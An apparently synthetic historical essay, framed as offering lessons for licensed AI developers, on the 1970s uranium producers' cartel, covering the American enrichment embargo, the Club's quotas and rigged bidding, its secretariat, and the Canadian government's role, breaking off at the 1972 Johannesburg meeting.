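# The 1970s Uranium Producers' Cartel, Its Antitrust Lawsuits, and Its Lessons for Licensed AI Developers

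## The uranium market and the American embargo before 1972

Between 1972 and 1975, a cartel of uranium producers in Canada, Australia, France and South Africa, together with the British company Rio Tinto-Zinc, divided the uranium market outside the United States and set minimum prices, with the support of several governments. People who design licences for AI developers might study the cartel because licensing can also leave a strategic product in the hands of a few companies that work closely with governments. The uranium case shows how such companies came to collude and what happened when they faced lawsuits in another country's courts.

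The producers formed the cartel at the end of a long slump. Canadian mines had expanded to fill American and British orders for nuclear weapons, but those orders had ended, and American rules shut the mines out of the largest civilian market. This history helps explain why the Canadian government sponsored price-fixing despite having its own competition law, and Canada later based most of its defence on it.

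### Yellowcake, enrichment and fuel contracts

Mines sell uranium as yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium oxide (U3O8) milled from ore and priced in US dollars per pound. A conversion plant turns the yellowcake into a gas, an enrichment plant raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in the gas, and a fabricator makes the enriched uranium into pellets and seals them in rods (Montange, 1986, *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery*). Uranium-235, which sustains the chain reaction in a typical reactor, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Most power reactors need fuel with 2% to 4%, though Canada's reactor design burns natural uranium.

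An enrichment plant splits uranium into a product richer in uranium-235 and a poorer residue called tails. The effort this takes is called separative work, and customers paid for it by the unit. The operator can choose how much uranium-235 to leave in the tails. Leaving more saves separative work but uses more natural uranium, so the choice affects how much yellowcake the mines can sell.

In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made that choice for nearly every Western utility. It ran both the American weapons-material programme and the promotion of civilian nuclear power, and it owned the enrichment plants. Clarence Larson, one of its commissioners, told Congress in *Statement by Clarence E. Larson* (1973) that the United States was still virtually the only supplier of enrichment in the non-communist world. The plants had been running at well under half their capacity since military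 demand fell away.

Utilities contracted for enrichment years ahead, often well before they began to build a reactor, because they could not run the reactor without it and the AEC was almost the only supplier. After 1966, most chose requirements contracts, in which the AEC promised up to a stated amount of enrichment for a particular reactor. The customer promised not to buy elsewhere, but did not have to take any minimum quantity. In 1973 the AEC moved to fixed-commitment contracts, which bound customers to quantities and dates years in advance. Yellowcake contracts also covered deliveries years ahead. Testimony in the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *International Uranium Supply and Demand* (1977) shows that foreign producers proposed prices in early 1974 for delivery in 1980.

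Uranium is also a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity. In *The International Uranium Market*, Neff and Jacoby (1980) put it at about 6% with yellowcake at roughly $40 per pound, so a 50% rise in the uranium price would add only 3% to the cost of the power. A utility that has already built a reactor will therefore pay almost any price for fuel, which makes uranium an attractive product for a cartel. During a glut, this hurts the mines, because a lower price attracts hardly any new buyers.

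### Weapons orders and the Canadian mines

Canada's uranium industry began as a supplier to other countries' weapons programmes. In the 1950s the Canadian government encouraged companies to open mines to supply the AEC and its British counterpart, the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the AEC bought 64% of Canada's early output, and Britain and unrecorded buyers took another 28%. Montange argues that the AEC in essence created the Canadian and South African industries, from which it had bought more than 100 million pounds of uranium by the early 1960s.

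By 1959 uranium earned Canada more than any other metal and was its fourth-largest export. That year the AEC told Canada that it would not use its options to buy more. It agreed to spread out the deliveries it had already ordered until the end of 1966, and the British spread out theirs until 1971. These details come from a background paper that the Canadian government issued in September 1976 and the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations printed. Ottawa wrote the paper to justify its part in the cartel, so its account of motives calls for some caution, but American records confirm most of the measures it describes.

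Stretching out the contracts softened the decline but did not replace the lost demand. At Elliot Lake in Ontario, the main mining district, most of the mines closed, and the town's population fell from nearly 25,000 to about 6,000. Civilian nuclear power was far too small to make up the difference. By Larson's figures, the working reactors that used enriched uranium in 1966 had a capacity of 1,700 megawatts in the United States and about 500 megawatts abroad, together roughly the output of two large modern plants.

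### American measures from 1964 to 1971

American mines also owed their existence to the AEC. The AEC's *Summary History of Domestic Uranium Concentrate Procurement Under U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* reports that companies built some thirty-two mills between 1947 and 1970 to supply the agency. American mines faced the same loss of military orders, but Congress could protect them.

President Johnson signed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act on 26 August 1964. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) called it the most significant change to atomic energy law in ten years. Before the Act, the government owned all enriched uranium in the country and leased it to users. The Act allowed utilities to own their fuel, so they could buy yellowcake on the open market and pay the AEC to enrich it.

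An open market would expose American producers to foreign competition, and they told Congress that they feared low-cost Canadian ore and South African uranium, a by-product of gold mining. The AEC offered not to enrich foreign uranium for American use until July 1975, when it expected domestic demand to be large enough to support the industry. The producers wanted a firmer commitment, so Dean McGee, the chairman of the mining company Kerr-McGee, proposed wording for a statute. Montange shows that Congress adopted it without substantial change. The law left out the 1975 end date and, as the U.S. Supreme Court later recounted, told the AEC to withhold enrichment from foreign uranium meant for American reactors "to the extent necessary to assure the maintenance of a viable domestic uranium industry."

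Montange suggests that the United States restricted a service, rather than using a simpler tariff or import quota, because of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war treaty that limited trade barriers. A tariff or quota might have broken the treaty unless Washington invoked its national security exception, but a government restricting its own service could argue that it was only setting terms. Even so, the State Department warned the AEC in June 1964 that the restriction might conflict with American trade policy, GATT, or both. The congressional committee that drafted the law replied that no one should regard such a "reasonable and flexible" restriction as a breach.

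The AEC's first written criteria for enrichment, which took effect on 23 December 1966, excluded all foreign uranium intended for use in the United States. This embargo applied to use, not purchase, so an American utility could legally buy Canadian yellowcake and store it. George White, the president of the uranium broker Nuexco, told the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations that he knew of only two that had done so. Canada calculated that the embargo closed off 70% of the non-communist market.

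The AEC also influenced the remaining 30%. In 1967 the agency said it was willing to sell enriched uranium outright to both foreign and American customers, and to price the natural uranium in it at $8 per pound of U3O8. A foreign utility could then get its fuel without dealing with a mine. According to the Canadian paper, this capped the price producers outside the United States could expect at about $6 per pound. The paper does not show how an $8 offer would lead to a $6 cap. Competition among mines with idle capacity probably accounts for some of the gap, in which case the AEC's offer was only one cause of the low price.

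Foreign producers could at least expect the embargo to end. In September 1968 the AEC said that it might lift the restriction by July 1973 or even earlier. But on 13 October 1971 it proposed to delay any general relief until the latter part of the decade. In an announcement that a newspaper carried as *AEC Asks Comments to Help Dispose Of Supplies of Uranium Concentrates*, the AEC justified the delay by citing the weak market and foreign producers' large stocks and spare capacity. The embargo had itself helped to create that spare capacity.

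In the same announcement, the AEC proposed to sell its own surplus of about 50,000 tons of U3O8, with deliveries from 1974. To protect American producers, the plan limited sales in any year to a quarter of domestic requirements, or half of the growth in those requirements since 1973, and capped annual deliveries at 7,500 tons. At that rate, the stockpile would have taken nearly seven years to deliver. The plan also allowed sales to foreign customers, but the Canadian government found no explicit provision in it to prevent disruption of foreign markets.

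### Split tails

After taking comments, the AEC chose a less visible way to dispose of the surplus in 1972. It kept the embargo in place and fed the stockpile through its own enrichment plants, under a policy called "split tails".

The arithmetic rests on the fact that enrichment creates and destroys no uranium. The feed must equal the product plus the tails, and the uranium-235 in the feed must equal the uranium-235 in the other two. Solving those two equations gives

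feed per unit of product = (xp − xt) / (xf − xt)

where xp, xf and xt are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the feed and the tails. Take fuel at 3% and natural uranium at 0.711%. With tails of 0.20%, each kilogram of fuel needs (3 − 0.20) / (0.711 − 0.20), or 5.48 kilograms of natural uranium. With tails of 0.30% it needs 6.57 kilograms, about a fifth more. The separative work goes the other way and falls from about 4.31 units to 3.42.

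The AEC planned to run its plants with tails of between 0.275% and 0.30% but to keep its accounts with customers as if the tails were 0.20%. With actual tails of 0.30%, a customer delivered 5.48 kilograms of natural uranium, the AEC added the missing 1.09 kilograms from its stockpile, and the customer paid for 4.31 units of separative work when the plant had performed only 3.42. The overcharge for enrichment was in effect the price of the stockpiled uranium. With separative work at $32 per unit, the Canadian government put that price at $10.50 to $12.00 per pound, while the figures above give about $10. Both estimates were close to double the price of yellowcake outside the United States, which was about $5.50.

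Customers would not have noticed a change, because the AEC had based its enrichment charge on 0.20% tails since 1967. But foreign mines lost potential sales. If the AEC had raised the tails openly, utilities outside the United States would have needed up to a fifth more natural uranium, and the mines that the embargo had left idle could have supplied it.

### Canada's stockpiles and protests

By then, the Canadian government had been paying for years to keep the country's mines open. It ran two stockpiling programmes between 1966 and 1970, which cost more than $100 million. It then joined one producer in a further stockpile to hold production at a minimum level from 1971 to early 1974. The companies also built up their own stocks. The stockpiling preserved the mines and the towns that depended on them, but it also added to the uranium that would eventually be sold.

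Ottawa complained to Washington repeatedly that the embargo violated GATT. Gray's *You could be jailed for just talking about the Great Uranium Cartel* quotes a 1970 diplomatic note in which Ottawa pointed out that Canada's industry had "developed in response to U.S. requirements" and was working at a third of its capacity, while American producers were close to full capacity. Ottawa asked for an early and definite date for the end of the embargo. The AEC responded in October 1971 with a proposal under which American utilities could not begin to use foreign uranium until 1977.

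The contrast in the note was somewhat too sharp. White testified that prices in the protected American market had also been at a "starvation level", and that about fifteen uranium mills there closed during the 1960s and early 1970s. So the whole industry had built too much capacity for weapons and was waiting for demand from reactors. The embargo did not cause that surplus, but it moved much of the burden onto producers outside the United States, and the stockpile policy added to it.

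In 1970 and 1971, Canadian ministers and officials also asked the governments of countries that bought Canadian uranium to help stabilise the market, without success. Utilities that could buy at distress prices had little to gain from helping to raise them, even if they would need viable mines ten years later. Canadian officials then turned to the governments of the other producing countries, and the talks that followed led to the cartel.

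### Cartels and American antitrust law

A cartel is an agreement among competing producers to keep prices above the competitive level, usually by setting them jointly, limiting output or dividing up customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade among the states or with foreign nations. Courts interpret this as banning only unreasonable restraints, but they generally condemn price-fixing and market-sharing between competitors without considering whether the arrangement had any benefits. The Justice Department can prosecute offenders as criminals.

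Private victims can also sue, and American law gives them a strong reason to do so. A plaintiff who proves that a violation cost it $10 million recovers treble damages of $30 million, plus its legal fees. In pre-trial discovery, each side can require the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. An American court can order a company to produce documents it controls in another country. Most other legal systems give private litigants far narrower powers to obtain an opponent's documents.

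## How the producers divided sales and fixed prices

The cartel's rules, minutes and price lists became public through the files of Mary Kathleen Uranium, a small Australian mining company. By Gray's count, about 200 pages left the company and surfaced in 1976. The U.S. House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations held a hearing on the cartel that November, and the House printed the papers with the hearing record.

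Rio Tinto-Zinc (RTZ) controlled Mary Kathleen through an Australian subsidiary. Much of the file is letters between Louis Mazel, who sold uranium for RTZ in London, and Harald Melouney, Mary Kathleen's general manager in Melbourne. Neither man expected outsiders to read the letters, so they are good evidence of what the members of "the Club", as they called it, had agreed. They are weaker evidence of what happened inside the Canadian and French groups, because Melouney sometimes had to guess.

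### The bargaining of 1972

Officials from Australia, Canada and France met in Paris from 1 to 4 February 1972. Uranex, which sold French uranium, had also invited the existing producers, who held a separate session without the Australians. The Australian delegates reported that the meeting was urgent because Spain and other European buyers would order 10,000 tons of U3O8 by the end of March, and the producers hoped to agree on a price to offer them. Those orders would leave only about 15,000 tons of demand outside the United States open for delivery up to 1977. (The Club counted in short tons of 2,000 pounds.)

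The French delegates blamed low prices on Nufcor, the South African mines' joint sales company, which they accused of undercutting other producers because it badly needed cash. They proposed a common price of $6.25 per pound for delivery in 1975, rising by 3% a year. Under their proposed division of the 15,000 tons, Nufcor would get 20 to 25%, RTZ and its Canadian subsidiary Rio Algom another 20 to 25%, the Canadian companies Denison and Eldorado 25% between them, Uranex 20%, and Australia 8%.

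The Australian government briefed its mining companies in Canberra on 28 February, and they rejected the 8% as unrealistically low. At a second meeting in Sydney on 2 March, they concluded that the foreign producers had underestimated them, and that the plan for a world club would probably collapse if Australia stayed out. They had reason to think so, because the Ranger deposit in the Northern Territory alone had proven reserves of more than 70,000 tons, over four times the demand that the Paris meeting was trying to divide.

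But Ranger was still an unmined deposit. Mary Kathleen's staff expected it to start production in 1977 at the earliest, so the Australian threat mattered mainly for the late 1970s. In a private assessment of 7 March, Malcolm Baillie, a manager in the RTZ group in Australia, added up what each Australian company hoped to sell and found that they wanted 52% of the open market in 1980. Baillie thought a reasonable aim would be a share of 10 to 15% up to 1977 and 25 to 30% from 1978.

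The companies sent John Proud, the chairman of the mining company Peko-Wallsend, to the next Paris meeting in mid-March. Proud asked that new Australian mines be allowed to produce 5,000 to 8,000 tons a year between 1977 and 1979. The Canadians thought it unreasonable to admit newcomers on that scale. Mazel believed he had talked Proud down to a single new mine producing 3,000 tons a year. In April the Canadian, French and South African groups accepted a set of percentages, while the Australians put off their answer until late May. All five groups then settled the quotas in Johannesburg in late May and early June.

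The table's final column gives the quotas for a third period, which the members added later. The revised figures date from November 1973, after a new Australian government had stopped approving export contracts.

| Group | 1972–77, as agreed in June 1972 | 1978–80, as agreed in June 1972 | 1972–77, revised | 1978–80, revised | 1981–83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 33.50% | 23.22% | 37.3% | 21.86% | 26.87% |
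| South Africa (Nufcor) | 23.75% | 19.26% | 26.4% | 18.30% | 14.77% |
| France (Uranex) | 21.75% | 19.26% | 24.2% | 18.38% | 22.39% |
| Australia | 17.00% | 24.44% | 7.6% | 27.81% | 24.57% |
| RTZ | 4.00% | 13.82% | 4.5% | 13.65% | 11.40% |

Australia had won twice what the French offered for the early years and close to what Baillie privately considered reasonable for the later ones. RTZ was the only company with its own quota, which covered the Rössing mine in South-West Africa (now Namibia), Palabora in South Africa and Mary Kathleen. Rio Algom sold within the Canadian share.

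The groups divided the market by percentage rather than by fixed tonnage. In mid-1972 they expected to share 26,000 tons up to 1977 and 45,000 tons from 1978 to 1980. Mazel explained to Melouney that Mary Kathleen's part of the RTZ quota was 2% of the actual total up to 1977, so a market 10% smaller would cut its tonnage by 10%. If reactors fell behind schedule, every member would lose sales in proportion, and none would have a special reason to take sales from the others.

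### Markets outside the quotas

Sales to utilities in France, South Africa, Australia and Canada did not count against the quotas, so each country's producers could supply their home market freely. The members also excluded contracts signed before 1 January 1972.

The United States was the fifth excluded market. The American embargo already kept foreign uranium out of American reactors, and the officials in Paris expected it to last until late in the decade, so there were few sales there to divide. Fear of antitrust law may also have been a reason. At the Sydney meeting in March, some participants pointed out that Getty Oil, an American company with ties to the Australian company Pancontinental, might have difficulty with American law if Pancontinental joined.

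The members continued to exclude the American market when they consolidated their rules in March 1974. They did not choose a winning bidder for enquiries from American utilities, and they did not have to report contracts that concerned only the American market. On paper, the Club did not set shares or prices for uranium used by American utilities. It did set terms for American companies that bought uranium to resell elsewhere, which affected Westinghouse.

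### Minimum prices and contract terms

The Johannesburg price list set a minimum price for each year of delivery. For most buyers, it rose from $5.40 per pound in 1972 to $7.50 in 1978. For buyers in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, the minimum was 20 cents higher. A parallel list covered uranium hexafluoride, the gas that conversion plants make from yellowcake. For deliveries after 1978, a seller could start from a base price at or above the minimum and raise it with costs, or leave the price to be negotiated later at the world market level. Either way, the seller could not promise a ceiling below the market price.

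The delegates in Paris had agreed in February that a minimum price alone would be too easy to evade, because a seller could offer discounts, subsidies or generous terms. Much of the rulebook therefore covers contract terms. Buyers had to pay 95% of the price within 30 days of delivery, and a seller who allowed more time had to apply interest of at least 8% a year. A customer could vary the quantity by no more than 10% for a reactor's first load of fuel and 15% for later loads. Sellers could not grant options for extra tonnage, and quotations normally lapsed after 90 days. Because all of these concessions are worth money to a utility, a member free to offer them could have charged the official price and still undercut the others.

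The pricing rules still had a gap for buyers who took equity in a mine. The members accepted in Johannesburg that they could not control such purchases, but they asked that the uranium itself still be sold at a price within the rules. By October 1973 Agip, a subsidiary of the Italian state oil group, had agreed to buy more than 10,000 tons from Ranger at the world market price. It would also acquire 10% of the project and take 10% of the output at cost, which lowered its average price.

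### The secretariat and the committees

The Club had an office in Paris, called the Uranium Marketing Research Organisation. The members wanted a Secretary with no ties to any of the five groups, and they thought the permanent office should be in a neutral country. But they appointed André Petit, who represented the French Atomic Energy Commission at Euratom, the European atomic energy body, and the office stayed in Paris. The five groups shared its costs in proportion to their average quotas. In 1973 these costs came to about 282,000 francs, or $57,500, nearly a third of which went on telecommunications and postage.

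Petit collected the members' enquiries, quotations, contracts and invoices and checked them against the rules. He also kept a tally of each group's sales and reported on it every quarter.

An operating committee, with a representative and an alternate from each group, directed his work. It was supposed to meet about every two months. The committee helped choose the winner of each enquiry and dealt with disputes over particular contracts. It could also change the price rules if a more senior policy committee approved. The policy committee handled quotas for later periods and the general direction of prices. Its attendance list for 31 January 1974 has 35 names, including Canadian and French officials.

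### How the Club handled an enquiry

The minutes of October 1973 show how the producers applied the system to an enquiry from the planned Leibstadt nuclear power station in Switzerland. The minutes do not include the tonnage, so suppose the utility wanted 100 tons, or 200,000 pounds, for delivery in 1977.

A member that received the enquiry had to pass it to Petit. He and the operating committee then chose a "leader", the group meant to win the contract, and a "runner-up". They aimed to fill all the quotas at the same rate, so the choice depended largely on how much of its quota each group had already sold. According to a table from July 1972, Canada had sold 54.6% of its quota for the years to 1977, almost entirely through one contract with Spain, while Uranex had sold only 6.2%. Mazel reported that the members hoped the French would win a contract in Sweden to help them catch up.

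For Leibstadt, the committee chose the Australians, acting together with Nufcor, as the leader, and Uranex and the Canadian company Eldorado, bidding jointly, as the runner-up. RTZ and the remaining Canadian companies could also bid, but not below the full minimum.

The minimum for European deliveries in 1977 was by then $8.95 per pound. The leader could go 20 cents lower and the runner-up 5 cents lower. The lowest bids that the rules allowed for 100 tons were therefore:

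- Australians and Nufcor: $8.75 per pound, or $1,750,000
- Uranex and Eldorado: $8.90 per pound, or $1,780,000
- All other members: $8.95 per pound, or $1,790,000

The utility would see several offers within about 2% of each other, which could easily look like competition. Members whose turn it was to lose still had to look like serious bidders. When the Club gave the lead on a Taiwanese enquiry to the Australians and Nufcor in 1972, Mazel told Melouney that RTZ would keep quoting and would have to pursue the business actively, although it had very little chance of winning.

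If the utility took the lowest offer, the Australians and Nufcor would send the contract to Petit, who would check its terms and share the price and quantity with the other members. As the committee had decided, Petit would count all 100 tons against the Australian quota, including any that Nufcor supplied, and the Australians would move down the queue for the next enquiry. Final accounts depended on actual deliveries, and later deliveries would correct any imbalance.

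A utility might still choose a more expensive bidder, for instance to avoid relying on one country. Under the consolidated rules, that bidder could keep the contract but normally had to offer the leader a subcontract. The committee waived this duty for the runner-up at Leibstadt. Members could also be slow to honour it. At the same meeting, the committee asked the Canadians to speed up a subcontract owed to the Australians on Gulf's sale to the Japanese utility Hokuriku.

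The producers kept the same method but changed the size of the leader's advantage over time. Under the original rules of June 1972, the leader could bid the minimum price, while the runner-up had to bid 8 cents above it and everyone else 15 cents above it. From January 1974, the leader could bid 30 cents below the minimum and the runner-up 10 cents below.

### Middlemen and Westinghouse

Some buyers intended to resell the uranium. The most important were the American reactor manufacturers Westinghouse and General Electric, which often sold a foreign utility its fuel along with the reactor. A reactor maker with its own supply of cheap uranium could take a customer away from the leader the Club had chosen.

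To deal with this, the Johannesburg rules required members to charge middlemen more. A member quoting to a "fuel/reactor manufacturer" or any other middleman had to start from the higher Japanese price and add another 15 cents. It had to know where the uranium would end up before quoting, and it kept the right to make its own offer to the final customer.

The first price list set a minimum of $7.50 for sales to middlemen for delivery in 1977, while the Club's leader could offer uranium to a European utility for $7.15. As a middleman, Westinghouse would have paid 35 cents, or about 5%, more than its own customer could pay by buying directly from a producer. It could match the producer's offer only by taking a loss on the uranium or making up the difference on the rest of the sale.

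Barry Lloyd, who represented the Australian companies, explained the policy in Sydney in August 1972, and Melouney noted that sales to middlemen such as Westinghouse and General Electric were "to be discouraged". Maurice Timbs of the Australian Atomic Energy Commission objected that nearly all the middlemen were American, and that discriminating against them might lead the US government to retaliate over enrichment, on which Australia's customers depended.

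The members also regarded Westinghouse as a rival. According to the agenda for an Australian meeting in November 1972, Westinghouse had offered the Swedish state power board fixed prices through 1985 in negotiations, and the producers might need to respond with fixed prices through at least 1979. A month later, Mazel was trying to rearrange a contract with the American utility Commonwealth Edison and disliked the idea that the utility might pass the RTZ group's uranium on to Westinghouse. The utility's representative replied that RTZ could not prevent this once the utility had bought the uranium.

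In October 1973, Nufcor told the operating committee that it had turned down a Westinghouse proposal to buy at 25% below Club prices. The following month, at a meeting in Las Palmas, the members agreed not to enter serious discussions with Westinghouse before consulting the Club.

These papers are strong evidence that the members agreed to charge Westinghouse more and to coordinate their dealings with it. It is less clear whether they refused to supply it altogether. The Johannesburg rule included a promise not to use the policy to shut any member out of a market. In October 1973 the committee also treated an enquiry connected with Westinghouse and the Swiss utility NOK like any other, naming Uranex as leader and the Canadians as runner-up. In January 1974 the members dropped the surcharges on middlemen and East Asian buyers and applied one higher price list to everyone.

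The Club treated German traders differently. Urangesellschaft, a Frankfurt company that bought and resold uranium, did not join but agreed in principle to sell only members' uranium and to follow all the Club's rules. In return, the Club exchanged information with it through Petit.

### Rivalries inside the Club

In March 1972, Mazel named two main obstacles to a quota agreement: the Australian position and Rabbit Lake, a new mine that Gulf was developing in Canada with the German company Uranerz. Gulf had already arranged to sell Uranerz 2,000 tons a year, so the mine would add to the uranium surplus and could supply German customers that the older producers wanted.

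Rabbit Lake also reduced what the other Canadian companies could sell. In July 1972, without firm information, Melouney estimated how they had divided Canada's expected 8,040 tons up to 1977. He thought Denison's special sale to Spain took 4,300 tons. Of the remaining 3,740 tons, he estimated that Rabbit Lake got 1,500, Denison and Rio Algom 840 each, and Eldorado 560. If he was right, the newcomer got a larger share of the general allocation than either of the two established private companies. The rules also exempted 3,200 tons that a seller abbreviated as UCL, apparently Uranerz's Canadian subsidiary, was to sell to the German utility RWE in the same period.

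Australia's new government, elected in December 1972, created a different problem by stopping the country's producers from signing export contracts. The other members could hardly leave the Australian share of the market unsold, but the Australians did not want to lose it permanently. At Las Palmas, the committee moved 1,383 tons of Australian sales from the first period to the second and raised the other groups' shares of the first. The change in percentages implies that the members now expected to share about 14,700 tons up to 1977, down from the 26,000 they had expected in Johannesburg.

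Petit pointed out that this solution did not guarantee the Australians any particular tonnage. A higher percentage of an uncertain future market might give them much more or much less than they had lost. Petit suggested instead exempting part of their later sales from their quota until they had made up the shortfall. But the March 1974 rules kept the new percentages.

The Australian companies also worried about new competitors at home. In August 1972, Proud asked ministers to refuse export permits to companies outside the existing group and to stop issuing uranium exploration licences in the Northern Territory until the market improved. He argued that new discoveries could upset the orderly marketing that the government wanted. His worry was reasonable because a quota system raises the price for outsiders as well as members, and only governments could keep outsiders from mining.

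In late 1973, Nufcor, Uranex and RTZ wanted to raise prices in their existing contracts with Japanese utilities. The Australians thought their position was too weak to reopen contracts, and the Canadians already had better prices. The first three went ahead together and agreed not to accept smaller tonnages in exchange for higher prices. By May 1974, Lloyd described a split in Canada, where one camp wanted to leave the Club and arrange sales between governments, and the other wanted to stay.

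### Cheating and its consequences

The members had good ways to detect cheating. There were only five groups, and a typical contract covered hundreds of tons and ran for years. Petit was meant to receive every quotation, contract and invoice for markets within the scheme. If a seller withheld a contract from the others, it had to explain why to the operating committee, which could order access. In October 1973, RTZ agreed to give Petit a price breakdown for a processed product it had offered in Japan, so that he could check that RTZ had not undervalued the uranium in it.

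Buyers could also expose a low price, because they gained by asking one member to match another's offer. In the Club's first months, RTZ and the French, who had held back from cutting their prices to the Japanese utility Chubu, learned that Nufcor and Ranger had each won a letter of intent for 1,300 tons. Nufcor and Ranger had quoted their prices after the producers began cooperating but before they agreed on minimum prices, so neither had broken a rule. Chubu then insisted on buying from RTZ at Nufcor's price.

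After what Mazel called "great resistance", the Club let RTZ offer 100 tons for 1977 and another 100 for 1978 at the lower price. As a penalty, it charged an extra 5% of the tonnage to RTZ's quota, which came to 5 tons in each period. This would have had little effect on RTZ, whose quotas were 1,040 and 6,220 tons.

Reporting was patchy even among members who wanted the Club to continue. In July 1974, Petit complained that RTZ had not told him about a bid to Agip. The Canadian group was sending summaries instead of contracts, and some of those were missing. Other groups had not sent documents he had requested in April.

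The rules printed by the U.S. House of Representatives contain no fines and no procedure for expelling a member who undersold. If Petit could not resolve a breach, the operating committee would review it at its next meeting. The committee could adjust quotas, as it did with RTZ's, and could presumably pass over an offender when it chose the next leader. In its April 1974 comments on the consolidated rules, RTZ proposed deleting the word "voluntary" from a section on sales after 1983, arguing that all the Club's rules were voluntary.

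Members could not sue one another either, because they had deliberately avoided a formal agreement. In May 1972 Mazel had insisted that the arrangement could only be unofficial, and that outsiders should believe the meetings were about exchanging marketing information. In December 1972 Mary Kathleen's lawyers asked whether RTZ had committed the company to the Club's terms. Mazel, who had sent Melouney the Johannesburg rules six months earlier, replied that there was no "Producers' Agreement" and that some producers had merely discovered "some similarities of ideas".

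The strongest deterrent to undercutting was the prospect of a price war. Mazel wrote in March 1972 that once one producer undercut the new prices, most of the others would cut theirs too. This threat works only while members expect to gain more from future cooperation than from a quick sale, and companies short of cash may not. A price war would also hurt the members who had kept to the rules. Canada's government refused export permits for sales that broke the terms, a sanction the Club itself lacked.

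By the spring of 1974, there were few bids left for the bidding rules to cover. Lloyd told Melouney that few producers were willing to quote at all. The Australians could not sign contracts, the South Africans had largely withdrawn, the French were worried about their supplies from Niger, and Denison was the only Canadian company still bidding. The members were already planning an open trade association in London, the Uranium Institute. According to an Australian newspaper article in the House record, the Club appears to have disbanded in June 1975, and the institute took its place.

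## How governments authorised and enforced the cartel

Of the governments behind the Club, only Canada's is known to have used its control of uranium exports to enforce the Club's prices and quotas.

Governments could support the cartel by bringing producers together to discuss prices, approving their agreements, ordering them to comply under threat of legal penalty, or owning companies that took part. The difference between approval and an order later mattered a great deal, because American courts might excuse a company that a foreign government had compelled to fix prices, but not one it had only encouraged.

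### The governments' roles in 1972

| Country | Convened producers | Approved the arrangement | Ordered compliance | Owned a participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes, in cabinet | Yes, from August 1972 | Yes, Eldorado and Uranium Canada |
| Australia | Yes, its own companies | Yes, informally | No known order | No |
| France | Yes, in Paris | Yes, by taking part | No known order | Yes, through its atomic energy commission |
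| South Africa | No known role | Unclear | No known order | No, the mines owned Nufcor |
| Britain | No | No known approval | No | No |

Historians disagree about who started the talks. *Canada's role in the international uranium cartel* (Stewart, 1981) credits the Canadian government. Jack Austin, Canada's deputy minister of energy, went to France in October 1971 to discuss the uranium market. That December, Canadian officials told the Australians that producers needed at least $6.00 per pound to cover their costs, earn a reasonable return and keep exploring. But Stewart also takes seriously a rival theory that Rio Tinto-Zinc (RTZ) was behind the cartel. A Gulf Oil report from July 1972 suggested that RTZ, Nufcor and Uranex had their own organisation before any government stepped in. Both accounts could be right if Canada turned a private understanding among three sellers into a scheme that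 covered nearly all sellers.

In France, the government and the producers are hard to separate. When Mazel proposed quotas in May 1972, he listed the French share under the initials of the state's atomic energy commission, and the Club's secretary, André Petit, came from the same body. Stewart suggests that besides higher prices, the French also wanted a long-term supply of Canadian uranium and a site for an enrichment plant near cheap Canadian hydroelectricity.

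The Australian government convened and encouraged its companies but left the decisions to them. Lloyd Bott, the senior official at the Department of National Development, chaired the Canberra briefing in February 1972. According to notes printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, he suggested that the companies appoint a spokesman to deal with the foreign producers, and said that the initiative had to come from the industry. In August his minister, Sir Reginald Swartz, came to lunch at a producers' meeting in Sydney and gave an address that Melouney described as friendly and encouraging. Two weeks later John Proud, the companies' representative, wrote to remind Swartz that the government had asked them to reach an arrangement to keep up the price of uranium.

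Proud's letter also asked for favours, including a ban on exports by newcomers, so he had a reason to present the arrangement as the government's idea. But he was writing to the minister responsible, who would have known if the claim was false. Stewart found that the Australian companies stayed in the Club even after the next government stopped their export contracts, because they hoped the policy would change.

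There is little evidence of what the South African government knew or wanted, and Nufcor's part in the talks does not establish either. British officials stayed away from the first meetings, although the participants kept them informed. RTZ therefore took part without known sponsorship from the British government.

The West German government also received reports on the talks and told Canadian officials that it was interested in secure supplies and orderly long-term prices, but it would not allow the German company Uranerz to take part. The Canadian government then brought in Uranerz's Canadian subsidiary.

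### Legal warnings in Ottawa

Canada's Combines Investigation Act made it a crime to conspire to lessen competition unduly, but it allowed some agreements that concerned only exports. According to Gray, the uranium arrangement could qualify for this exception only if every Canadian producer joined. Otherwise, those that did join, including the government's two companies, could be guilty of a crime. Gulf Minerals and Uranerz, the partners in the Rabbit Lake mine, were reluctant to join.

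In March 1972 the Justice Department and the director of investigation, who enforced the Act, warned the cabinet that the plan ran a considerable risk of breaking criminal law. Austin gave the producers a milder warning on 10 April. He said the director thought the arrangement was legal as he then understood it, but that it could become illegal if it forced Canadian producers to decline orders. This assurance was of little use, because producers can hardly divide up customers without turning some away.

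Competition officials had early notice of the scheme. Stewart notes that the Department of Consumer and Corporate Affairs, which administered the Act, sent a representative to a meeting with the producers in Ottawa on 15 February. The Department of External Affairs sent nobody to that meeting or any later one, although the plan depended on foreign governments and was likely to cause trouble with the United States.

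Ministers gave Parliament a partial account of the talks. In March the energy minister, Donald Macdonald, told a House of Commons committee that the government had taken steps to arrange international discussions about the uranium industry. He did not mention that companies were taking part, or that they were discussing prices and market shares.

The cabinet asked officials to study three ways around the legal problem: amending the Act to exempt uranium marketing for six years, creating a federal marketing agency, or issuing a regulation under the Atomic Energy Control Act, which already gave the government broad authority over uranium. The cabinet could issue a regulation by itself, whereas an amendment would have needed a vote in Parliament and probably a public debate about the cartel.

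### The request in Johannesburg

The cabinet wanted the producers to ask for the regulation. According to Gray, ministers had already decided that the legal risk was unacceptable even if the cartel ended in 1977, and Austin had orders to draft the regulation. Austin did not tell the producers about the decision or his orders.

Fourteen representatives of the Canadian producers met at a Johannesburg hotel on 28 May 1972, the evening before the international talks. John Runnalls, the government's uranium adviser, took the minutes. Austin first told them that the other countries would insist on an agreement lasting until 1980. After most of the producers had accepted this, he raised the Combines Investigation Act. He said that an arrangement up to 1977 seemed "a reasonable business risk", but that a longer one carried a substantial risk of breaking the law.

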